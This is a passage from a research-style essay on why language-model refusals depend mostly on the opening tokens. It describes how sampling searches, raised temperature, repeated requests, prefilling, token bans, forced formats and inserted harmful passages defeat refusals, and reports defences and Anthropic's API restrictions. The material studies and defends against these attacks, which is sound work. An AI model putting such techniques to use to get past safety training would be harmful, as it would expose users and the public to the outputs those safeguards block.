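The measured probabilities support a weaker version of the argument. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that base models gave to each actual next token. For both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. With ε at 0.5, the theorem's limit on ‖A‖² is 1, which every possible next-token distribution meets, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The push on a token with a probability of 0.5 is 0.5, about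 half of what the unlikely opening word receives.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the measurement as evidence for a "soft" version of their assumption. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where several wordings can express the same thing. This is a reasonable defence, since a model that could use either "illegal" or "unlawful" in the middle of a refusal is still refusing. But SFT would still push the model towards one of the two words, so the later distributions could change in wording while the model stays just as likely to continue the answer. That would fit the formatting differences that Bach and colleagues found.

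Bach and colleagues offer a third explanation, that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence everything after them and depend on less text themselves. This should apply to training on any subject, so it doesn't by itself explain Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning training changes tokens throughout an answer. The explanations from Young and from Lyu and colleagues fit that finding better, since a maths solution can go wrong at any step and a base model's predictions of how to continue it are often uncertain.

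Lyu and colleagues' account also implies that an answer can change direction after its opening. In their tests, inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal often led aligned models to continue harmfully. They counted a continuation as harmful if its first 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of common refusals, a method that tends to overcount. Still, the result suggests that a refusal depends on the text continuing to look like one, and that the opening matters most because it normally determines whether the rest does.

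### How fine-tuning removes refusals

When Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, six gradient steps undid most of its refusals and changed mainly its probabilities for the opening tokens. Further training can therefore remove the refusals that safety training added. The opening tokens change most because each training step pushes up a target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An aligned model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so 1 − p is close to 1 there, but it gives the later tokens a fairly high probability once the first ones are in place.

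Qi and colleagues then tested whether the opening tokens were responsible. They repeated the fine-tuning on harmful examples with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to the rest. The penalty reduced the rate of harmful output from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama 2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose such a penalty, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

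### Diffusion language models

In the models discussed so far, the first words of an answer are also the first words the model produces. This isn't always true of diffusion language models, which start with a response made up entirely of blanks and fill it in over a series of denoising steps. At each step, the model predicts a token for every position and the decoding procedure fixes some of those predictions, so a word near the end of the answer can be fixed before the first word.

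In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). In the aligned versions, the refusal words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps, and within the first 2% to 8% of positions in the response.

To separate the effects of time and position, Wang and colleagues placed a one-sentence refusal at different positions in a 128-token response before denoising began. Another model judged the answers.

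| Base model | No refusal placed | Refusal at the start | Refusal halfway | Refusal three-quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.3% harmful | 7.7% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream | 66.5% harmful | 10.9% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

A refusal placed late in the response still made LLaDA's answers much safer. This could not happen in a model that writes from left to right, because it would already have written the earlier words. For Dream, a refusal placed three-quarters of the way through the response had almost no effect. Position therefore still matters, and the early generation steps only partly take over the role that early words play in left-to-right models.

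Wang and colleagues also varied the step at which they intervened. If the model's top prediction at any open position was "sorry" or "can't", they fixed that word in place. In the base models, this reduced harmful answers at the earliest steps but made little difference after about the eighth. They detected refusal signals during 98% of the aligned LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the decoding procedure fixed them in place in only 4.1% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. In these models, changing which predictions the decoding procedure keeps, and when, can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, or the reverse, without changing the weights.

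### Newer and larger models

Qi and colleagues' main results come from models with 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Later small models still begin refusals with stock phrases. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5 7B began with "I'm sorry, but I". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that, on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, "I" opened the large majority of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers. The same was true of "I" and "As" together for Qwen3 8B. We would expect predictable openings if alignment were shallow, but they don't prove that it is, because a model could begin every refusal the same way and still be able to stop a harmful answer later.

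Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so their first word is not the start of the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. The first word of the thinking barely predicted whether the model would refuse. But when Ri and colleagues cut the thinking off after 20% of its length and drew eight final answers from each beginning, the answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse. The models scored below 0.2 on a scale where 0 means full agreement and coin flips would score 0.875. Early text still settles whether these models refuse, but it can be hundreds of words long instead of three or four.

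Developers can also move the point at which a model settles whether to refuse. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Most of the change from training appeared in the assessment, which fits Young's prediction that training changes a model most where the harm is decided. Even before training, replies were safe every time Ma and colleagues forced the written decision to be a refusal, much as starting the reply with a refusal had worked on Qi and colleagues' base models. In one version of the method, instructing Llama to reply in this format raised its average share of safe replies in multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 66.3%, and training then raised it to 90.4%. Training also increased refusals of harmless requests on one test from 8.0% to 20.4%.

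*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a clearer exception. Its method trains models to reason about safety, and the trained models' KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety-related requests but low for general ones. Shallow alignment is therefore not inevitable. However, high divergence at later positions does not by itself show that a model would abandon a harmful answer it had already begun, because changes in style also raise divergence.

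The evidence for large commercial models is indirect, because outsiders cannot measure the divergence at each token without probabilities from the base model, which companies normally keep private. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and still lists letting users write the opening of a response among the risks of commercial services. Developers have since released newer models, and a company can stop users from writing the opening without making the model's alignment deeper.

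## Changing temperature and other sampling settings

The simplest way to change decoding is to adjust the sampling settings, which alters neither the weights nor the prompt. In the worked example, preference training left a 0.086% chance, at a temperature of 1, that a reply to a harmful request would not open with a refusal.

### The worked example at other temperatures

Temperature divides the gap between two logits by T. With only two possible openings, it follows that

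odds of refusing at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

The odds are about 1,159 to 1 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces them to their square root, about 34 to 1, while lowering it to 0.5 squares them, giving about 1.3 million to 1. The last column of the table shows the results of the earlier formula for repeated attempts, using 100 independent draws.

| Temperature | Non-refusal opening in one draw | At least one in 100 draws |
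|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00007% | 0.007% |
| 1 | 0.086% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 94% |

Sampling more times can make up for a lower temperature. A 50% chance of getting at least one opening that isn't a refusal takes about 800 samples at temperature 1 and about 24 at temperature 2.

A top-p cutoff of 0.95 removes the non-refusal opening at all three temperatures. If the software applies temperature before the cutoff, the non-refusal opening remains available only above a temperature of about 2.4, where the probability of the refusing opening falls below 95%.

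Temperature can matter more in a real model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose that 1,000 tokens shared the 0.086% equally. At a temperature of 2, they would together have 48% of the probability, and a top-p cut of 0.95 would keep about 900 of them. Most of these tokens would probably begin nonsense, though. Even an opening that isn't a refusal may not lead to a useful answer, because the model may change the subject or refuse a few words later. Temperature also affects every later token, so raising it enough to make an answer more likely to start also makes the answer more likely to become incoherent.

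### High temperatures in real models

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports measured equivalents of these figures for seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The test covered 2,650 requests, about half of them harmful, and three judge models voted on each response. When a model refused a request under greedy decoding, its reply at a temperature of 2 was still a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average. With ten replies per request, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

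If every refused request had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, 57% of requests would lose it at least once in ten independent replies. The measured share is lower partly because some of the lost refusals became gibberish. Failures probably also cluster on certain requests, while the models refuse others almost every time. Some of the original refusals were mistakes, because the models also refused some of the harmless requests.

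Models often still refused when they didn't open with their usual refusal phrase. Qwen2.5 7B's wording differed from its greedy output within the first four tokens in 43% of samples, and about half of those samples no longer began with a known refusal phrase. Yet about 93% of its replies on the same test set were refusals.

An operator can recover most of the lost refusals by changing the decoding method. The method the paper is named after first runs a short greedy trial. If the trial begins like a refusal and stays one, the software returns it. Otherwise, it discards the trial and samples normally. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical waiting time for other requests. But someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave the trial out.

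Raising the temperature does not always produce more unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) varied the temperature of a version of OLMo 3 7B that had received only supervised fine-tuning. On one set of requests, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% at temperatures from 0 to 1, rose to 8.3% at 1.3, and fell to 5.7% at 1.6. At 1.6, the model fulfilled none of the requests in a second test, which the paper attributes to degenerate text rather than safer behaviour.

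Temperature has a larger effect when something else has already weakened the refusal. In the two-option formula, a model that refuses 90% of the time at temperature 1 refuses only 75% at temperature 2, a much bigger drop than in the worked example. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two reasoning models with additional safety training. Attack success generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k, and temperature mattered most. On a test of jailbreak prompts, attack success climbed sharply once the temperature passed 0.8.

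### Larsen's study of repeated requests

Larsen's study covered the range of temperatures that ordinary applications use. Its 876 requests came from two public test sets and contained no jailbreak wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the four models' 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. The earlier finding that 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label is based on all 20 responses to each request. The table shows how many requests received more than one label within the five responses at a single temperature.

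| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Every model changed its label more often at temperature 1 than at 0, although Qwen3 levelled off after 0.7. But full compliance with harmful requests was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that some of the more random responses were too incoherent to count as help. Another possible reason is that raising the temperature can turn answers into refusals as well as refusals into answers. If a model usually answers a borderline request, flattening its probabilities makes a refusal more likely.

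Many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When Larsen counted them as compliance instead, the share was 17.8%.

Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By this measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and 20% of those about misinformation. The 112 copyright requests also received full compliance 45.9% of the time. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough. Still, inconsistent answers about whether to reproduce a song lyric reflect uncertainty about the rule, and are weak evidence of how firmly a model refuses to help build a weapon.

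This matters for one of Larsen's more alarming figures. Among the combinations of model and request that produced any full compliance, the median number of attempts needed to get it was only two. That figure covers 454 of the 3,504 combinations and excludes the 87% in which no response fully complied. A model that needs two attempts on average complies about half the time, so in at least half of the 454 combinations the model was not reliably refusing to begin with.

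#### Changes under greedy decoding

A temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, so all five responses to a request should be identical. Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, but Qwen2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Between 5% and 12% of requests had responses that received different labels. One likely cause is that graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then produces slightly different logits. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs.

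Some of the variation in labels came from the judge, Claude. Larsen looked at requests whose five greedy responses were identical, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. Claude gave mixed labels for one of 643 such requests to Llama and nine of 154 to Qwen2.5. At least nine of Qwen2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 were therefore judging errors, and there may be more because the check only covers identical responses. Claude ran at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

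A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. Keeping only the responses they agreed on reduced the share of requests with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The difference between those two figures measures the effect of sampling better than the 18% to 28% range, which includes the noise.

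### Searching for the worst setting

An attacker who controls decoding can try many settings. By 2024, researchers were testing a search that generates responses to a request under many combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p and keeps the most harmful one. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes a version with 49 settings. An automatic scorer picks the response to each request that looks most harmful, and a second model decides whether it counts as harmful. Another version draws eight responses at each setting, for a total of 392 per request in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined.

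In 2024, Qi and colleagues ran a search of this kind on Llama 2 7B Chat. It produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests in one test set and 84.3% in another. Under standard decoding, the model gave no harmful answers to the first set. After they retrained the model to go back to refusing partway through a harmful answer, the figures fell to 11.3% and 1.0%.

Much of the effect in the original figures may have come from the number of attempts rather than the settings. With 49 independent responses per request, a 1.6% chance of harm in each would be enough to reach 54.9%, and 3.7% would be enough to reach 84.3%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an aligned Llama 2 7B, drawing 100 responses per request at the default temperature, and by their own reading about 42% of the requests got at least one successful answer. Repetition alone was evidently enough for many requests, but the requests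 and judging differed from those of Qi and colleagues, so comparing the two results can't separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition.

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published a smaller search on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They drew 12 responses to each of 104 plainly harmful requests across a range of settings. At most 9% of the requests got a harmful answer from any version of either model. Ma and colleagues say the rate was low because they started from instruction-trained models, while the original search targeted models that had only been pretrained. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 54.9% and 84.3% also came from a model trained to refuse.

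The smaller number of draws accounts for part of the difference. If all requests were equally vulnerable and the draws were independent, a 9% success rate with 12 draws would become 32% with 49. Uneven vulnerability would make the increase smaller, so 32% is roughly the upper limit, still well below the 2024 figures. The models also had to write down a decision before replying, as in Ma and colleagues' other tests, which may have made them safer. The comparison suggests that newer small models resist this search better than Llama 2 did, but doesn't show by how much.

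Before Ma and colleagues' own training, sampling occasionally led Llama to write a decision to comply where it would have refused under greedy decoding. About two-thirds of those responses were harmful, compared with almost none of the responses that kept the decision to refuse. After training, the models almost never switched to complying. One group of Qwen3 versions still changed its written decision in 20% to 30% of samples, but only between refusing and redirecting the user to something safe.

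This kind of search requires control over the settings. Some providers no longer let users change the settings on their hosted models, but users can still send the same request many times.

### Speculative decoding

Providers also change decoding to make it faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large target model checks them together, which takes less time than producing them one by one. If the draft model is less safe than the target model, some of its harmful suggestions might conceivably get through the check.

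The standard check provably rules this out. Suppose the draft model gives a token v probability d(v) and the target model gives it p(v). The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p(v)/d(v)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to p(v) − d(v) where this is positive, and zero elsewhere. Token v then appears through acceptance with probability min(p(v), d(v)) and through replacement with probability p(v) − min(p(v), d(v)). These add up to p(v), the probability of v under the target model alone.

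At a temperature of 0, the target model puts all its probability on one token, so the draft model's proposed token is accepted only if it matches. The output should therefore be the same with or without the draft model, apart from rounding. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, using three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models and tests of refusal, jailbreak resistance, bias and truthfulness. With the standard check, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs were identical to those of the target model alone. Only ten of the rest received a different safety score, and overall refusal rates did not change.

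Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original draft model. When each draft was paired with an unmodified target model, the resulting text was identical in all 4,006 cases. Changing the number format of the calculations altered the wording of roughly half the outputs, but moved no safety score by more than 2.7 percentage points.

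The guarantee is only that the draft model adds nothing, so a target model with a 2% chance of answering a harmful request keeps that chance. The guarantee also depends on the strict check. Some systems accept any proposal that is plausible under the target model, which saves more time but can change the distribution at temperatures above 0. Kadadekar tested one such relaxed check and found no effect on safety, but only at temperature 0, where it works almost like the strict one. The experiments could also have missed differences of up to 7 or 8 percentage points for a single pair of models, and they covered only one serving program.

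### What a single sample misses

Many safety tests draw one response to each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy response with 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1, using 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak wording. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses |
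|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many responses, even a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one for about 63% of requests. That does not seem to have happened with Olmo, since 82% of its requests had no flagged responses. For each of those requests, the chance of a harmful answer is probably below 0.03%, about a third of the 0.086% in the worked example. Some refusals in real models are therefore much firmer than the example suggests, and others are much weaker.

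Small samples can also rank models wrongly. With up to about 1,000 responses per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed when more were sampled.

The number of samples a test needs depends on its purpose. Larsen found that, for Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 90.3% of the time, and three responses matched it 94.8% of the time. But a majority label hides rare failures, because a request with four refusals and one harmful answer counts as refused. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested and warns that three or fewer samples underestimate the risk.

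*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 samples per request. This is enough for failures that happen fairly often, but the estimate for a rare failure can settle at zero because the test stopped too early. Fifty refusals in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

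Drawing 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method, importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then correct for having done so:

estimated chance of harm = average of h(y) · p(y) / u(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if response y is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(y) is its probability under the real model, and u(y) is its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe model counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It needs access to the weights and, like the other tests, relies on a judge to recognise harm.

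Angell and colleagues used it to check how much the wording of a request matters. Another model reworded each request 25 times without attempting a jailbreak. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. By comparison, doubling the temperature in the worked example made a non-refusal opening only 33 times as likely. A test that uses a single wording can therefore miss a weak refusal even if it draws thousands of responses.

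## Forcing the opening words, and the controls providers have withdrawn

Temperature, top-k and top-p leave a refusal as the most likely opening, so a person who relies on them has to keep sampling until an unlikely opening comes up. Other decoding controls, which also leave the model's weights unchanged, let a person constrain the text directly by writing the first words of the answer, banning certain tokens or requiring a particular format.

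### Bans, boosts, formats and prefilling

All of these controls multiply the model's next-token probabilities by factors that the user chooses, and then rescale the results to sum to one:

p′(v) = f(v) · p(v) / Σᵤ f(u) · p(u)

Banning a token sets its factor to 0. Adding a number b to a token's logit sets its factor to eᵇ at a temperature of 1, which makes the token more likely if b is positive and less likely if b is negative. Requiring a format sets the factor to 1 for every token that keeps the text valid and 0 for all others. Prefilling is equivalent to setting the factor to 0 for every token except the one the user wants, at each of the first k positions. In practice, the software inserts those tokens and starts generating after them.

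Top-k and top-p also use factors of 0 and 1, but they always remove the least likely tokens first. The controls described here can remove the most likely token and keep an unlikely one.

In the worked example, preference training multiplied the odds of refusing by e¹⁰. If every refusal began with the same token, subtracting 10 from that token's logit would exactly cancel the training. The model would refuse 5% of the time, like the base model, and banning the token would reduce that to zero.

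Real refusals come in many wordings, so banning one of them has less effect. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, often refused without its usual phrase at a temperature of 2. Banning a token redistributes its probability among the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had. The aligned Llama 3 8B opens with "I" about 95% of the time, so banning that token would make every alternative about 20 times as likely, including the openings of other refusals.

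How a required format affects refusals depends on what it lets the model write. The model can refuse in a free-text field, but not when the format accepts only one letter from a list, as in multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* takes its title from this effect. However, a single letter gives the user far less information than a full answer would.

Prefilling is the most direct of these controls because it determines what replaces the refusal. A ban only rules some words out.

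### Skipping the refusal

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Raising the temperature slightly increases the first factor, but it can reduce the second by making the text less coherent. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose the model in the worked example gives a harmful answer half of the time after a compliant opening. Ordinary sampling would then produce a harmful answer in at most 0.043% of replies. Doubling the temperature would raise this to about 1.5%, if the extra randomness did no damage. Writing the opening for the model would raise it to 50% without any extra randomness. The forced words occupy the same place in the text as words the network generated itself.

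To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the first few tokens of each of their 330 ready-made harmful answers and let it continue. With five tokens (roughly three or four words), 42.1% of the results were harmful, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. The first five tokens therefore accounted for most of the effect, as one would expect if safety training had mainly changed the opening of the model's answers.

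The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests under standard decoding. Forcing the opening seems to have taken the aligned model most of the way back to that level, though the comparison is loose because the base model wrote its own openings. Under the strict scoring, the other 43% of the aligned model's answers could include weak or rambling continuations as well as refusals.

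### Training a model to recover

If the weakness comes from safety training that covers only the start of an answer, developers could train on answers that start badly. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They gave the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and trained it to continue with the refusal.

To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests x′ with the answers y′ that the original model had given to them. Training then minimised

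α · average of [−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · average of [−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability despite the harmful opening. The second is small when the model still answers ordinary requests as it did before. The constant α, which Qi and colleagues set at 0.2, determines the relative weight of the two terms. In half of the cases k was 0, so the model was also trained to refuse from the first word. In the other half, k was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens appear only after the vertical bar, as text that the model reads, so the objective never rewards the model for writing them.

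Qi and colleagues could not repeat Llama 2's alignment from the beginning because its developer had not published the full procedure, so they applied the new training to the finished chat model. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this training. The last two rows cover attacks that use optimisation to find text that makes a compliant opening likely when added to a request.

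| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model became slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of its answers that an automatic judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The comparison uses everyday instructions, so it might not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

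The retrained model also differed more from the base model at later positions in a harmful answer, so the training affected more than the opening. But every forced opening tested was shorter than the 100 tokens covered in training, and the failure rate rose gradually as the openings got longer. The results therefore do not show how the model would respond to several hundred tokens of harmful text. The optimised attacks still worked nearly a fifth of the time.

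Recovery training gave less protection against changes to the weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on harmless data, the retrained model lost fewer refusals than the original. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the retrained model's safety training, although in several cases it gave fewer harmful answers than the original after the same fine-tuning.

### Departures later in the answer

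Recovery training teaches a model to abandon a harmful answer it has begun. In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested the reverse order by inserting a harmful passage into a refusal. These insertions often worked, even after a long stretch of refusal.

A longer protected opening does not prevent this. Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tendency to continue a text as it began. That tendency also keeps ordinary answers on topic and consistent in style, so developers cannot simply train it out. They would have to teach the model to break off only harmful answers, at any point in the text.

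Lyu and colleagues propose doing this with adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly looks for inputs that defeat the current model and trains on them. For each harmful request, the method searches for the partial answer from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, then changes the weights so that the model returns to the refusal from that point. In practice, they insert harmful passages at random places in a refusal and train on the worst case among them.

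This made models more resistant to such insertions and kept them competitive against prefilling and several common jailbreaks. Lyu and colleagues call it an initial implementation. A search over random insertions can also miss worse cases, so good results against random insertions are weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who carefully chooses the passage and its position.

An insertion requires the ability to write into the model's answer. For a hosted model this means prefilling, because a refusal followed by a harmful passage is just a longer prefill. A provider that refuses prefilled requests therefore blocks both methods, whether or not its model could recover from them.

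### Tests on large commercial models

The clearest evidence about larger models comes from their developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that prefilling had sometimes produced harmful behaviour in several evaluations. It found in an internal test that an early version of the model was seriously vulnerable to prefilling. Targeted countermeasures reduced this weakness, but the finished model remained slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors. Prefilling was available to programmers but not to users of the chat application.

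A year later the weakness was still there. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 is "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models" to prefilling. It was also more likely to continue text in which it had supposedly begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also observed this. Anthropic judged the behaviour neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

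These statements compare Claude models with one another, so they cannot be compared with the 42% and 57% for Llama 2. They do show that more capable models are not necessarily better at recovering from a bad opening. Between Opus 4 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also stopped accepting prefilled answers from customers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights and both reject prefilled answers, so customers could not exploit a weakness that Anthropic and at least one outside tester could still measure.

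Rejecting prefilled answers does not prevent a related technique, in which an attacker gives the model a long invented dialogue where the assistant has already behaved harmfully, and then makes a new request. This technique works through the text of the conversation and needs no control over decoding. In one evaluation, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 complied with requests for harmful advice made this way about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 had.

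### What Anthropic has withdrawn

Prefilling used to be an advertised feature. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic offered it for "better steerability", and programmers used it for harmless purposes such as making an answer begin in the right format. Anthropic extended prefilling to requests with tools (outside programs that a model can call) in January 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). From February 2026 onwards, the notes list restrictions on prefilling.

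| Date in 2026 | Models | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | No prefilling |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Error if temperature, top-p or top-k is not at its default |
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | No prefilling; thinking always on |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Error if temperature, top-p or top-k is not at its default |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | No forced tool use |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Thinking always on; no forced tool use |
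| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | No forced tool use |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | Prefilling and sampling settings can return an error |

Each row gives only what the log records for that model, and later models generally keep the earlier restrictions. For example, Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, still doesn't support prefilling or the sampling settings, according to *Day 0 Support*, a guide to LiteLLM's software for connecting programs to many companies' models.

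By default, Opus 5 writes out its thinking before it answers, but programmers can switch this off except at the two highest effort levels. Anthropic warns that with thinking off, the model may occasionally write a tool call as ordinary text. On Opus 5.5, trying to switch thinking off returns an error, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Programmers can only ask for more or less thinking by setting the effort level.

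Ri and colleagues found that whether a reasoning model will refuse is often settled early in its thinking, so a user who could switch thinking off would remove that stage.

Forced tool use is closer to prefilling because it requires the model to respond with a tool call, which rules out a plain-text reply and therefore an ordinary refusal. On Opus 5.5, programmers can forbid tools or leave the choice to the model. If they want it to use a particular tool, Anthropic tells them to explain in the prompt when that tool applies.

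Anthropic has kept one control that limits which tokens the model can produce. Opus 5.5 still supports structured outputs, which guarantee that an answer follows a format the programmer specifies. This appears to be a form of grammar-constrained decoding, since Anthropic mentions compiling a grammar for it. The programmer can fix the format of the answer, but the model still thinks first, and Anthropic's safety classifiers still check the exchange.

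The restrictions came with new models and do not apply to all older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, accepted both prefilling and changed sampling settings, so Anthropic warns that programs written for it can fail on Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, still accepts changed sampling settings. Users lose the controls on an older model when Anthropic retires it, and the company scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 30 November 2026.

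### Reasons for the restrictions

Anthropic's release notes give no reason for withdrawing prefilling or the sampling settings. Safety may be one reason, since the company's own tests had repeatedly found that prefilling could draw out harmful behaviour. But preventing misuse may not be the only one, because Mythos 5 also rejects prefilled answers, even though Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners and has lifted some of its other safeguards for them.

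Prefilling may also have become unnecessary for its most common harmless use, which is getting a model to answer in a particular format. Structured outputs do this more reliably, because a forced opening encourages a format without guaranteeing it. They left their trial stage on 29 January 2026, a week before Anthropic released the first model without prefilling.

Always-on thinking could be another cause, since an answer that must begin with the model's own reasoning cannot begin with the programmer's words. Anthropic announced always-on thinking and the ban on prefilled answers together for Fable 5. But always-on thinking cannot be the full explanation, because Opus 5 rejects prefilled answers even though programmers can switch its thinking off.

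The restrictions on sampling settings may have been meant to protect performance. The log shows that in May 2025, before the restrictions, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, "to increase answer quality and decrease tool errors". It also began to let programmers adjust top-p while a model was thinking, though only between 0.95 and 1. A company that has tuned a model to work well at one setting has a reason to stop customers from choosing a worse one, regardless of the effect on refusals.

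Watermarking is another possible motive for the restriction. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets software recognise the model's output later, and it usually depends on how tokens are drawn. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries its watermark, but that Sonnet 4.6's text may lack it if the programmer has changed the temperature, top-p or top-k. This exception doesn't apply to Opus 4.7 because it rejects those changes. However, Anthropic had fixed Opus 4.7's settings more than six months before the announcement, so the restriction may have helped the watermark without having been introduced for it.

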